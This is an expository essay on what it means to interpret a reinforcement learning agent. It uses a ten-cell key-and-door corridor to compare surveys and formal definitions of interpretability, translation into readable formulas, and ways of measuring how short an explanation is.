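# What Counts as Interpreting a Reinforcement Learning Agent

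## What is there to interpret in a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on its environment, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. It isn't told the right decision for each situation, but over many attempts it shifts towards ways of acting that bring in more reward. The best-known successes are in Go, video games and robotics.

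What an agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network as a long list of numbers that nobody can read as a strategy. Many researchers are trying to put it into a form that people can use. Their methods differ widely, partly because they disagree over definitions and partly because there is more than one thing to interpret in an agent.

### A corridor with a key

A toy task helps illustrate the vocabulary. An agent moves along a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a key in cell 0 and a locked door in cell 9. The agent starts in cell 5 without the key and can step left or right. It picks up the key when it reaches cell 0, and opens the door when it reaches cell 9 with the key. Opening the door earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. If the agent tries to move into a wall, or into the locked door without the key, it stays where it is.

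A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to decide. Here it consists of the agent's cell and whether the agent has the key. That gives twenty combinations, but the agent never has to decide in two of them, because it cannot be in cell 0 without the key, and reaching cell 9 with the key ends the run. The remaining eighteen decision states are cells 1 to 9 without the key and cells 0 to 8 with it. In each, the agent has two possible *actions*, left and right. An *episode* is one run from the start to the opening of the door.

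The key has to be part of the state, because the right move in cell 5 depends on it. If the agent could see only its cell number, it would need to remember whether it had been to cell 0. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this general case: the agent keeps an internal state, updates it after each observation, and chooses its action from that. The word "agent" therefore covers the rule for choosing actions together with any memory or search that the rule relies on. (Whether something as simple as a corridor-walker deserves a name that suggests aims is a separate dispute.)

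The rule itself is the *policy*. It gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, and researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first move. From cell 5 the shortest route is five steps left and nine steps right. The only reward comes on the fourteenth move, and with γ at 0.9 the return is 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. A *value function* gives the return to expect from a state if the agent goes on following a certain policy. Under the best policy, cell 5 is worth 0.25 without the key and 0.73 with it, since the door is then only four moves away.

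The best policy is to go left without the key and right with it. Only the discount makes this policy uniquely best. With γ at 1 and no time limit, an agent could flip a coin for every move until it found the key, then walk right, and still get the full return of 1. This would take 79 moves on average, compared with 14 for the best policy.

### Why the network is hard to read

A table with one row per state would be enough for eighteen states, and anyone could read it. Most tasks that interest researchers have too many states for a table, or a continuous range of them. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that designers then approximate the policy or the value function, most commonly with a neural network.

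Suppose someone trained a small network on the corridor anyway, with two inputs (the cell number, and 1 or 0 for the key), a middle layer of sixteen units, and two outputs that score left and right. It would have 82 adjustable numbers, more than four times as many as the table has rows. The rule "go left without the key" would be spread across the network's calculations, and no single number need correspond to it.

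Being a network only partly explains why an agent is hard to interpret, though. A network with a single unit could compute 2k − 1, where k is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not, and the agent could go right whenever the result is positive. This is the best policy, and it is easy to understand. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a person may be able to follow a network with only a few hidden nodes but not a very deep decision tree. Training rewards an agent for its return and gives no extra reward for computations that are easy to follow.

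*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the wider field, argues that interpretation is generally harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Actions have long-term consequences, actions and states depend on each other, and the agent has to gather its own data by exploring. The first step of the best policy takes the agent away from the door, which looks like a mistake unless the reader knows about the reward thirteen moves later.

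### Five things one might interpret

Surveys divide the subject in different ways. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers into three groups by what they try to explain: a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the policy. Milani and colleagues also use three categories, but one of theirs includes the training process. Neither survey treats the inside of the network as a separate target. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a short overview of methods for trained agents, gives it more attention. Together these schemes yield five objects of interpretation, and the corridor shows how much they differ.

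One thing to interpret is a single action, such as the corridor agent's step left in cell 5. One explanation identifies the features of the state that mattered. The agent had no key, and with the key it would have gone right. Another explanation compares the returns that each action leads to. At a discount of 0.9, stepping left has an expected return of 0.25 and stepping right has 0.21, because a step right has to be undone later, which adds two moves. Saulières finds both kinds of explanation in the literature, under the names "feature importance" and "expected outcomes". Both are true of the corridor agent, but someone who wanted one might be dissatisfied with the other.

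Interpreting the whole policy means saying what the agent does in all eighteen states, including those it never enters. The rule "left without the key, right with it" does that. The surveys disagree about how to classify methods in which the agent's policy is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Milani and colleagues classify them as explanations of single actions. Saulières classifies them as explanations of the policy, reasoning that the readable policy is the main result and the explanation of any one action follows from it.

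Behaviour results from the interaction between the policy and the environment, and it contains less information than the policy does. Starting from cell 5, the best policy passes through fourteen of the eighteen states and never reaches cells 6 to 9 without the key. The agent's choices in those four states don't affect these episodes, so sixteen policies (two choices in each of four states) produce the same walk, and even a complete description of it can't show which of them the agent has. If the agent started in cell 7 instead, some of these policies would send it left to fetch the key, while others would send it to the locked door, where it would push for ever.

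One thing to interpret is the network's internal computation, meaning what happens between input and output. Two networks might choose the same action in all eighteen states but compute it differently. One might have an internal quantity that tracks whether the agent has the key and determines its action, while the other might have learned something closer to eighteen memorised cases. Watching the agent walk the original corridor would not distinguish them. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes two ways of looking inside. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to detect a concept such as "has the key" from the network's internal activity. They can also intervene, for example by copying the activity of some components from a run in which the agent has the key into a run in which it does not, and checking whether the choice flips from left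 to right.

The last object is the course of training, or how the agent came to be this way. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after every move corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimates are stored in a table and all start at zero. The first time the agent opens the door, only one estimate changes, the one for stepping right in cell 8 with the key. On the next straight run, the change spreads back one state, to cell 7, and each further straight run extends it by one more state. If every run is straight, it takes fourteen runs to reach the starting state. The estimates therefore favor going right with the key well before they favor going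 left without it, but the finished policy does not show this order.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) argues that researchers have done little in-depth, objective analysis of the training process. It recommends looking at how a policy changes while its return stays the same. With the coin-flipping agent, for example, a researcher who plotted only the undiscounted return would miss the change, because the curve would stay flat at 1 while the agent went from wandering for 79 moves to walking straight to the key.

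### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

"Interpretability" and "explainability" are the main terms in this literature, but authors use them inconsistently. Glanois and colleagues distinguish them sharply. They treat interpretability as a passive quality that a model has because of its form. Explainability is active, in that someone applies an external method, usually after training, to give insight into a model's workings and decisions. An agent whose policy is the two-line rule would be interpretable. The 82-number network would not be, though one could explain it by fitting a small tree to its choices. The distinction matters in practice because the fitted tree might not match the network's choices, whereas the two-line rule is the agent's actual policy and so describes it exactly.

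They add that both notions depend on the observer and the context, so what satisfies an engineer may be useless to a legislator. They also apply interpretability to the inputs the agent receives and to any models of the environment and of reward that it uses, as well as to the policy. If the corridor agent receives its position as an arbitrary code instead of a cell number, even a short policy becomes hard to understand.

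Saulières uses one label for both approaches, admittedly "by abuse of language", to survey everything that makes an agent's behaviour understandable to a user. This is convenient for a survey, but it groups rather different achievements together. Of the 88 works the survey lists on readable policies, 54 concern policies that are readable from the outset, and 34 fit a readable substitute to an opaque policy. Many authors mark this difference with the terms "intrinsic", for models people can understand directly, and "post-hoc", for explanations that come after training.

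Other definitions add to the confusion. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) notes that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton regards explanation as post-hoc interpretability, while Miller treats the two terms as equivalent. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses "interpretability", for brevity, to mean only work that studies trained networks without changing them, which is nearly what Glanois and colleagues call explainability. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper uses to understand what it means by an "interpretable agent".

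Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation accounts for a model's output on one particular input, while a *global* one covers the model as a whole. "It stepped left in cell 5 because it had no key" is local, and the two-line rule is global. Local explanations do not always generalize to a global one. Imagine an agent that, without the key, goes left in cells 1 to 5 but right in cells 6 to 9. The local explanation is still correct for this agent, since the key does determine its move in cell 5. But it fails as a general account, because the agent steps right in cell 7 when it has no key.

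Researchers took this pair of terms from work on classifiers, which make one decision at a time. An episode of fourteen moves fits the pair awkwardly because it is more than one decision but less than a policy. Saulières counted 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences, and suspects that borrowing the terms has shaped the field. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, since the 176 include another 13 works that summarise an agent by showing selected stretches of its behaviour.

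### No agreed definition

Researchers in the field acknowledge that they lack a shared definition of interpretability. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) announced a workshop on interpretable policies in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* and named the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm as the biggest challenge. They wanted the workshop to discuss, among other questions, how explainability differs from interpretability. A year later, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, an overlapping group, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), still reported "no clear definition of policy interpretability" and concluded that claims depend on the definition an author chooses.

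One of their examples is a paper proving that, for a certain class of mazes, some small decision tree always gives an optimal solution. The paper concludes that performance and interpretability need not conflict in mazes, but this assumes that people would find the tree interpretable, which the proof does not show. The tree's tests combine several features in a weighted sum, and user studies have found trees of this kind harder to understand than ordinary ones.

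The 2025 paper does report agreement on one notion, simulatability, the idea that interpretability should involve how people understand a policy's actions in given states. That is a reasonable place to start, but it covers only actions and policies. An account of where the corridor network registers the key, or of when in training the agent first began to turn left, could be correct without helping anyone predict the agent's next move.

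## What does it mean to express an agent's knowledge in another system?

Many researchers treat interpretation as a kind of translation that restates what an agent has learned in a form people can read. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021), for example, presents a method that allows a learned policy "to be expressed in a way that is understandable by a person". Interpretation as translation is a broader idea than simulatability.

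Translating an agent's knowledge into another system requires a source (the agent or part of it) and a target, such as a decision tree, a program or English. It also requires a mapping from source to target, a statement of what the mapping must preserve, and a reader who can use the result.

In the corridor, the source might be the 82-number network. The target system is English, with a vocabulary of "key", "left" and "right". The result is "go left without the key and right with it". The mapping could be to run the network in all eighteen states and summarise its choices. The summary preserves every action but omits the calculation behind it. The reader is anyone who knows English and wants to predict the agent's moves. An engineer who wanted to repair the network would need a different translation, since this one doesn't show which of the 82 numbers to change.

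It can be hard to state what a mapping from an agent's knowledge to another system should preserve. *Thoughts on Retrieving Knowledge from Neural Networks* (2019), a short forum post, describes a hypothetical agent trained in the block-building game Minetest and asks when in training it learns that a pickaxe is a tool. One way to make the question precise is to borrow categories from a program like the game's own code, in which "pickaxe" might be a subtype of "tool". A researcher could then test the agent's behaviour. Tools in the game do not stack, so an agent that never tries to stack pickaxes has learned something about tools. But it might avoid stacking iron pickaxes and still try to stack bronze ones, and no list of tests is sure to catch every such gap. The researcher could instead map the network's learned model onto the program's categories in a way that preserves structure, but would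 then have to decide which structure matters.

### A definition for policies

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) gives an explicit version of the translation idea for reinforcement learning policies. The researchers wanted to use reinforcement learning to find good decision strategies for people, such as a strategy for choosing which facts to look up before making an investment. The learned policies were opaque, so people could not follow them. The researchers' algorithm, AI-Interpret, turns such a policy into a short logical formula and then into a flowchart.

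The formulas are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state and an action. A formula joins predicates with "and" into conjunctions, and joins the conjunctions with "or". It accepts some actions in each state and rejects others, and the policy it defines picks at random among the accepted ones. For the corridor, one such formula is

(no key AND moves left) OR (has key AND moves right)

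The researcher supplies the list of predicates, L, and sets a limit d on the length of the longest conjunction. The researcher also sets α, the share of the agent's expected return that the formula's policy has to achieve. Among the formulas that qualify, the best is the one that reproduces the most recorded decisions, or demonstrations, of the agent:

maximise I(f) over formulas f in DNF(L, d), subject to E[G(f)] / E[G(π)] ≥ α

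Here DNF(L, d) is the set of allowed formulas, I(f) is the number of demonstrations that f reproduces, G is the return, and π is the agent's policy. The corridor formula has conjunctions of length 2, keeps all of the return, and reproduces all fourteen decisions in an episode from cell 5.

Setting d to 1 rules out that formula but still allows "no key OR moves right". This formula accepts both actions without the key and only a move to the right with it, so it describes the agent that flips a coin to choose each action until it finds the key. When γ is 0.9, this policy earns about 17% of the best policy's return. When γ is 1 and there is no time limit, it earns the full return and would pass even if α were 1. Whether the formula counts as an acceptable translation therefore depends on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with the reader.

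AI-Interpret sorts the demonstrations into clusters before it searches for a short formula that fits them all. Whenever the search fails, it drops the cluster that looks hardest to describe and tries again. Skirzyński and colleagues count this as a strength, because the formula captures the essence of the policy without its quirks. This suits their purpose of giving people a good strategy, but it would be much less suitable for a safety inspector, because the dropped demonstrations may include the agent's rare mistakes.

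They also ask more of the reader than most definitions do, because a person who receives the description has to be able to carry out the strategy. They ran experiments to check that people could. The definition doesn't require the source to be a neural network, and a later paper, *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021), adapted the method to people. Volunteers planned routes through a graph and paid a small fee for each hidden reward they uncovered. The algorithm turned their clicks into formulas, then used a dictionary of predicates to turn the formulas into sentences. Its descriptions of four strategies were about as understandable as those researchers had written by hand, and these strategies covered half of the relevant cases.

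How an agent's knowledge is expressed depends heavily on the researcher's choice of target system. The framework in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) searches for policies written in a high-level programming language, but the designer first supplies a "sketch", a template that the program has to fit. The paper reports policies that transfer easily to new environments, assuming the sketch is well designed. If the designer left "has key" out of the vocabulary, a corridor agent would look far more complicated than it is.

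### Interpretation as improvement

Other formal definitions are more general, though their authors developed them mainly for models that make predictions. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, define interpretability relative to a *target model*, which can be a person but can also be any simple model, such as a short decision tree. A procedure takes information from a complex model and passes it to the target model. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

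e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)

where e(M) is the target model's expected error on some task before it receives the information, and e(M′) is its error afterwards. A δ of 0.5 means that the information at least halves the error, and smaller is better. The target model has to stay in the same class throughout. If it is a linear model, it can change its weights but cannot start multiplying inputs together.

One of their examples concerns predicting the cost of patients' medical care. The complex model sorts diagnoses into 264 groups, and the target is a linear model that experts can read, with only 32 groups. The linear model can't use anything the complex model has learned about how diagnoses interact, because it has no terms for interactions.

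Dhurandhar and colleagues mention reward as a possible measure of performance, so the definition extends naturally to agents. For example, a target model might choose its move in the corridor with at most one yes-or-no test. It starts with the rule "always go right", which is wrong in the nine states without the key, so its error over the eighteen states is 9/18. If it can test for the key, information from the trained agent can reduce its error to zero, so δ is 0. If it can test only the cell number, it will still be wrong in at least eight states even with that information, because cells 1 to 8 each require different moves with and without the key. The best it can do is learn to go left in cell 9, which gives an error of 8/18 and a δ of 8/9. Its return from cell 5 does not improve, because it now moves back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever.

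This example shows why it makes sense to define interpretability relative to a reader, but it also shows a weakness of the definition, which rewards information that improves performance on a task even if that information is not true of the agent. Suppose a researcher can give the target model either the two-line rule or an exact account of the faulty agent, which, without the key, goes left in cells 1 to 5 but right in cells 6 to 9. Suppose also that the target model can use both. If the task is to open the door, the rule is better, because it leads to no errors and the exact account leads to four. If the task is to predict the agent, these counts are reversed.

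The definition allows either task, so a researcher can fix the problem by choosing the second. But learning *from* an agent is a different aim from learning *about* it, and only learning about it is interpretation in the sense that matters for checking whether the agent is safe. The most general form of the definition does not mention a complex model, so useful information from any source would count. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept a related consequence. If the information makes the target model worse (δ above 1), they compare the procedure to a teacher who is "interpretable but bad".

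### Interpretation as agreement between two systems

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, start from two systems that process information, A and B, and ask when A understands B. If only their outputs are visible, A understands B on an input x when the outputs nearly match:

dist(A(x), B(x)) < δ

Here dist is some measure of distance and δ is a small tolerance. If the steps in between are visible too, the condition is stricter. For every intermediate result in B there has to be a matching one in A, in the same order:

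dist(aᵢ, bᵢ) < δ for every step i

A may have extra steps that match nothing in B, so A can understand B without B understanding A. The share of inputs on which the condition holds, u, measures how much of B is understandable to A.

Pan and Zhang developed this for image classifiers, but it also applies to a policy if x is a state and the output is an action or a set of action probabilities. If the agent has memory, x must also include the agent's memory. Let A be a person who has the two-line rule in mind. If we compare only actions, the person understands the best policy in all eighteen states, so u is 1, and understands the faulty agent in fourteen, so u is 0.78.

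The stricter condition distinguishes agents that the looser one does not. The person's reasoning matches the steps of a network that tracks the key, but it matches only the outputs of a network that has memorised eighteen cases. If the person had memorised the cases instead, their reasoning would match the steps of the second network and only the outputs of the first. Unlike δ-interpretability, this definition gives a description no credit for improving on the agent.

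Pan and Zhang want A to be the human mind, but they explain that nobody can write that down. A person might recognise a handwritten 4 as two strokes that cross, as one stroke and a plus sign, or at a glance without noticing any parts. There may be infinitely many such processes, and psychologists cannot yet express them as formulas. In practice, Pan and Zhang instead train a network layer by layer, show a user what each unit responds to, and keep the units the user finds meaningful. This checks each step separately, which is weaker than finding a human train of thought that matches the whole sequence.

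### A reader with a vocabulary and limits

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, address the same difficulty by describing an idealised reader. This "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary, a way to decide how far each word applies to a given object, and limited computation. A model f is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions.

The model and the user have to agree on what the words mean. If a change to the input z makes the user judge that a word w applies more strongly, the model's own score for that word has to go up as well:

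c(g·z) > c(z)

where c is the model's score for w and g is the change. Only the direction matters, because the size of a score is a matter of convention.

The words also have to account for everything the model does. If a change leaves the scores of all the shared words as they were, it has to leave the output as it was:

f(g·z) = f(z) whenever c(g·z) = c(z)

where c now stands for the whole list of scores. Finally, the model has to combine the words in a way that the user can follow. Barbiero and colleagues express this limit through changes that leave a manageable function the same. A linear function of one concept, for instance, always equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side, so f(c) = ½(f(c + h) + f(c − h)) for any distance h. A user who can follow only linear functions can follow only models that pass this test.

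The theory is written for predictive models and illustrated with apples, but it can also be applied to a policy, which is a function from inputs to outputs too. If the vocabulary contains only "has the key", the network that computes 2k − 1 meets all three conditions, provided that its k goes up when the agent picks up the key. Moving the agent from cell 5 to cell 6 without the key doesn't change whether "has the key" is true, and the network's choice stays the same. The faulty agent does not meet all three conditions, because the same move changes its choice from left to right. It does meet them once "is past cell 5" is added to the vocabulary, and a reader who learned that this extra word was necessary would have found the fault.

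A robot's inputs, such as its joint angles, vary continuously. For inputs like these, Barbiero and colleagues turn the second condition into a measurement. They compare the direction in which the output changes fastest with the directions in which the words' scores change. For a single output, the measure is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the output's direction and the space spanned by the words' directions. A value of 0 means the words account for all of the output's local sensitivity, and 1 means they account for none of it.

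Unlike the others, this theory sets conditions on the model itself, so a model that meets them already uses the reader's language and needs no translation. For an opaque agent, the conditions show how far it is from that language but don't produce a readable version. The theory doesn't specify the reader, who could be an expert, a group or another AI system. Barbiero and colleagues compare changing the premises about the reader to changing Euclid's postulates, which leads to a different but consistent geometry.

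### What the agent knows

All these definitions leave open what "knowledge" means. It could mean knowing which action to take, what the action leads to, or what is worth reaching. The corridor policy has a different translation in each case.

If knowledge means knowing which action to take, the two-line rule contains all of it. The formulas of Skirzyński and colleagues express this kind of knowledge, as do policies written as programs.

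If it means what the action leads to, the translation should describe a sequence of events, such as the agent taking five steps left to fetch the key, then nine steps right to open the door. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) produces such summaries, called Abstracted Policy Graphs, which group similar states and show how the agent is likely to move between groups. For the corridor, the graph could have three nodes, for "no key", "has key" and "door open".

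It is less clear that the agent knows any of this. If it stores only the two-line rule, it has no information about the door or the number of moves, so whoever draws the graph has to get them from the environment. An agent that has learned a value function also stores information about the distance to the reward, though not the route. With γ at 0.9, a state n moves from the door has a value of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so a value of about 0.73 means four moves and about 0.25 means fourteen. Even if two agents behave identically, the same graph can therefore translate what one has learned but add to what the other has learned.

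If knowledge means knowing what is worth reaching, the translation might be "it is trying to open the door". Goals are then the target system, but the policy alone does not determine which goal to name, because an agent rewarded for both picking up the key and opening the door would learn the same two-line rule.

In *Challenge*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Filan (2021) challenged readers to know everything that the best Go-playing program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without trying it, and could write a new program that played the same way "without copying over all the numbers". One commenter objected that the challenge confuses two meanings of "know". A person who knows a game has a model of it in mind, whereas a game that the program lost in training may leave only a 1% change in the strength of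 one connection. To know what the program knows in that sense, the commenter argued, a person would have to reproduce the whole program, and would then just be running the copy to see what it would do. Filan doubted that this was true of programs that search ahead, such as the leading Go program KataGo, and saw no reason to be confident of it even for a network without search.

The objection is a good reason to say which kind of knowledge a translation covers, but a weaker reason to give up on translation. A description of which moves the agent makes, or where they lead, can be right or wrong whether or not the agent "knows" anything in the way a person does.

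### Translations that preserve everything

We can test the translation definition by looking for translations that satisfy it too easily. For example, someone could write out the corridor network's 82 numbers as a few lines of code. The source is the agent, the target system is a programming language, and the mapping preserves every action and intermediate result. Programmers can read the language and run the code, but running it tells them no more than running the agent did.

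A full table of states and actions preserves every action but none of the calculation. An eighteen-row table works well as an interpretation, but a table with billions of rows does not, even though each row is just as clear. Commenters on *Challenge* discussed a real example, the tables that give the correct result for every chess position with only a few pieces left. One asked what it would mean to understand such a table fully, beyond understanding the algorithm that built it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that for some purposes it is enough to have a giant object that people can read one piece at a time. The tables meet that standard, since each entry means something like "this position is a win for White".

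Short descriptions can also be trivial. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Similarly, a few lines of Q-learning code, the rules of the corridor and the random seed describe the corridor agent completely, because they determine its final policy exactly. But readers would still have to run the training to find out whether the agent goes left or right.

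The formal definitions differ in how well they exclude such cases. Pan and Zhang's definition does not exclude them if A can be any system, because a copy of a network agrees with the original at every step and so counts as understanding it perfectly. Skirzyński and colleagues limit the length of each conjunction but not the number of conjunctions. If the predicates include ones such as "is in cell 3", the whole corridor table fits within a length limit of 3, with one conjunction per row. In practice, AI-Interpret would not return the table, because it picks the formula with the fewest distinct predicates among those that perform about equally well.

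δ-interpretability excludes trivial translations through the limits of the target model. A target model with a single yes-or-no test can't use 82 weights or eighteen rows. Barbiero and colleagues' user would reject the printed network because the vocabulary has no word for the output of a hidden unit, and would reject a huge table because it takes too much computation. In each case, a limit on the reader rules out the trivial translation, whereas requiring the translation to preserve more would only favor the printed network. A limit on length is usually substituted for a limit on the reader, though the training code shows that limiting length alone is not enough.

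Philosophers have reached a similar view. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) argue that standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks, so the weights and the input explain the output, however complicated they are. Interpreting an explanation means deriving another from it that is easier to understand. On this account, the two-line rule interprets the network, while the printed network only explains why the agent stepped left, because it is no easier to understand than the original. They also distinguish interpretations that are exactly equivalent to the original from those that approximate it, and global interpretations from local ones. They had medical AI in mind, but their account applies to a policy without change. It leaves ease of understanding to be judged separately, and the formal definitions try to measure it.

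### Can a formal system understand anything?

Some readers will object that only people can understand things. On this view, when a decision tree improves after receiving information from a network, or two systems produce matching results, no one has understood anything, so it shouldn't be called interpretation.

Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that when an observer cannot simply ask whether one party has understood another, the only evidence is a change in what the learner can do. They argue that the same holds for people, who can only really know that they have understood a concept themselves by trying a relevant task. A simple model can then stand in for a person as a lower limit, assuming that a person could use at least as much as the model can.

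The reply is reasonable as a claim about evidence, but how strong it is depends on the task. A learner who has memorised the corridor table and one who has grasped the rule both get all eighteen states right. Extending the corridor to twelve cells, with the door in cell 11, adds four states where the rule still works but the table has no entries. Dhurandhar and colleagues let the researcher choose which cases to test, so a careless choice would give memorising and understanding the same score. Researchers who test people, as Skirzyński and colleagues did, have to make the same choice.

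Formal readers, unlike people, also have fixed limits. The target model in δ-interpretability must stay in its class, and the bounded formal user keeps the same vocabulary, whereas people can learn new words. *Thoughts on Retrieving Knowledge from Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical network that has discovered general relativity in a world whose mathematicians lack the tools to state it yet. They couldn't read even a perfect translation, at least at first. A commenter on *Challenge* suggested judging a Go program by whether its knowledge would fit into a year of training for professional players. By that standard, an agent could be interpretable to people willing to study it for a year, even though a definition with a fixed reader would count it as a failure.

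## How short must an interpretation be?

A printed copy of the corridor network preserves everything about it but doesn't help anyone understand it, so definitions of interpretation usually also require conciseness. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which covers neural networks in general, proposes choosing the most concise explanation among those that are faithful to a model. Skirzyński and colleagues similarly limit the length of the conjunctions in a formula.

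A limit on the length of an interpretation is useful only if we also state what the interpretation must preserve. Gauderis and colleagues point out that "a mathematical function" is a valid but useless description of any part of any network. We must also choose a language, because we can't measure a description's length until we know the terms in which to write it.

### The vocabulary sets the length

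The best policy for the corridor takes eighteen rows as a table but only one test with two outcomes as a decision tree. The tree is shorter only because "has the key" is available as a test.

Suppose the agent instead receives each state as a randomly assigned code number from 1 to 18, and the tree can only test whether the code is above some value. The tree now needs a separate leaf for every unbroken run of codes with the same move. Nine lefts and nine rights in random order form ten runs on average, so a typical tree would have nine tests and ten leaves. The agent behaves exactly as before, but its description is longer because tests on the code no longer match the pattern in its moves.

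Now suppose the agent sees only a picture of the corridor, made of 2,000 pixels. If the camera never moves, the agent needs to check only one pixel, at the spot where the key lies. The tree becomes "if pixel 143 is yellow, go left, and otherwise go right", which is as short as the original but means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what is at pixel 143. If the camera does move, one pixel is not enough, because the agent has to recognise the key wherever it appears. A small network with one layer of sixteen units and a single output would have 32,033 adjustable numbers. A researcher could label its output "has the key" and apply the same one-test tree to it.

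That tree still has three nodes, but whether the full description also includes 32,033 numbers depends on the reader. People who look at the picture can see whether the agent has the key, so they can understand "has the key" without the numbers, but an engineer who has to check the description needs them. Readers who rely on the phrase alone assume that the network's "has the key" means what they mean by it. They may be wrong, because the network may respond to anything yellow.

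The same thing happens in published work. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. An earlier system, NUDGE, uses logical rules to choose the basic actions. It needs 16 rules containing 46 predicates, and an average decision takes about 24 checks. Emunds and colleagues use neural networks for surfacing, fighting and rescuing, and use rules only to choose between these skills. Their version has 4 rules with 4 predicates, and an average decision takes 3 checks.

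Most of the complexity has moved into the skills, and Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their counts cover only the rules. The counts also exclude recognising objects such as divers, because the experiments give the agent a ready-made list of objects and positions. Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why the agent picks a skill and what they trained the skill to achieve, but not how the agent carries it out. The rules can explain why the submarine surfaced, for example, but not why it swerved on the way up.

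A second version of the system has even lower counts, with 2 rules, 3 predicates and 2.5 checks. Its rules explain less, however, because they may allow several skills at once, and a learned network then picks among them. Emunds and colleagues call this "only partially interpretable".

### Ways of counting

Even with a fixed vocabulary, length can be measured in several ways. The table below applies five common measures to three descriptions from the corridor. The first is the one-test tree for the best policy. The second is a two-test tree for the faulty agent, which goes the wrong way when it is past cell 5 without the key. The third is a deliberately bad description of the best policy, with a separate leaf for every state.

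| Measure | Best policy, one test | Faulty agent, two tests | Best policy, one leaf per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes (tests and leaves) | 3 | 5 | 35 |
| Depth (most tests for a decision) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Rules | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Longest conjunction, including the action | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average tests per decision, over all states | 1 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

The length of the longest conjunction is the weakest of these measures. Eighteen rules that restate the whole table score the same as the three that describe the faulty agent if the rules can use words such as "is in cell 3". Skirzyński and colleagues call the limit on conjunctions "a proxy for interpretability" and use other counts to choose between formulas that meet this limit.

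All five measures are defined for trees or sets of rules. To compare a tree with a linear formula or a small network, researchers need a unit that applies to all of them, such as the description's size in bytes or the time a computer takes to produce an action from it. These units depend on the programming language and the machine, so researchers still have to choose a target system.

### Following one decision and reading the whole model

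The measures in the table also differ in scope. Depth and average tests measure the work behind one decision, while nodes and rules measure the size of the whole description. Lipton (2016) drew this distinction within simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He suggests that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. To do so, they should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. But a tree's size can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf, so he proposes two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single output.

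A full decision tree of depth 20 does well on one subtype and very badly on the other, because each decision uses only 20 of its 1,048,575 tests. At two seconds per test, a person can follow any one decision in 40 seconds, but reading the whole tree would take 24 days without sleep. In a linear policy with 20 inputs, each decision uses all of the weights, so following one decision means going through the whole model.

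Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable in itself, not even decision trees or lists of rules. How long a person can reasonably spend reading a model is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude, so a million tests would be too many to read by any reasonable standard.

Researchers often try to secure both kinds of simulatability with one limit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models for prediction, caps the depth of its decision trees. This works when the cap is low. A tree of depth 5 has at most 63 nodes, which a patient person could read, but a tree of depth 20 can have over two million.

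Which subtype matters depends on what the reader wants to do. An investigator who needs to know why an agent braked at a certain moment can follow one path through the tree, but an inspector who wants to know that the agent never accelerates towards a pedestrian has to check every path. Experiments with people usually test only whether they can follow a single path. For example, *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree and some situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and asked which action the tree would choose.

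Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. The tree that tests pixel 143 is simulatable, since anyone can check the pixel's colour and read off a move, but it isn't decomposable for a reader who doesn't know what the pixel shows.

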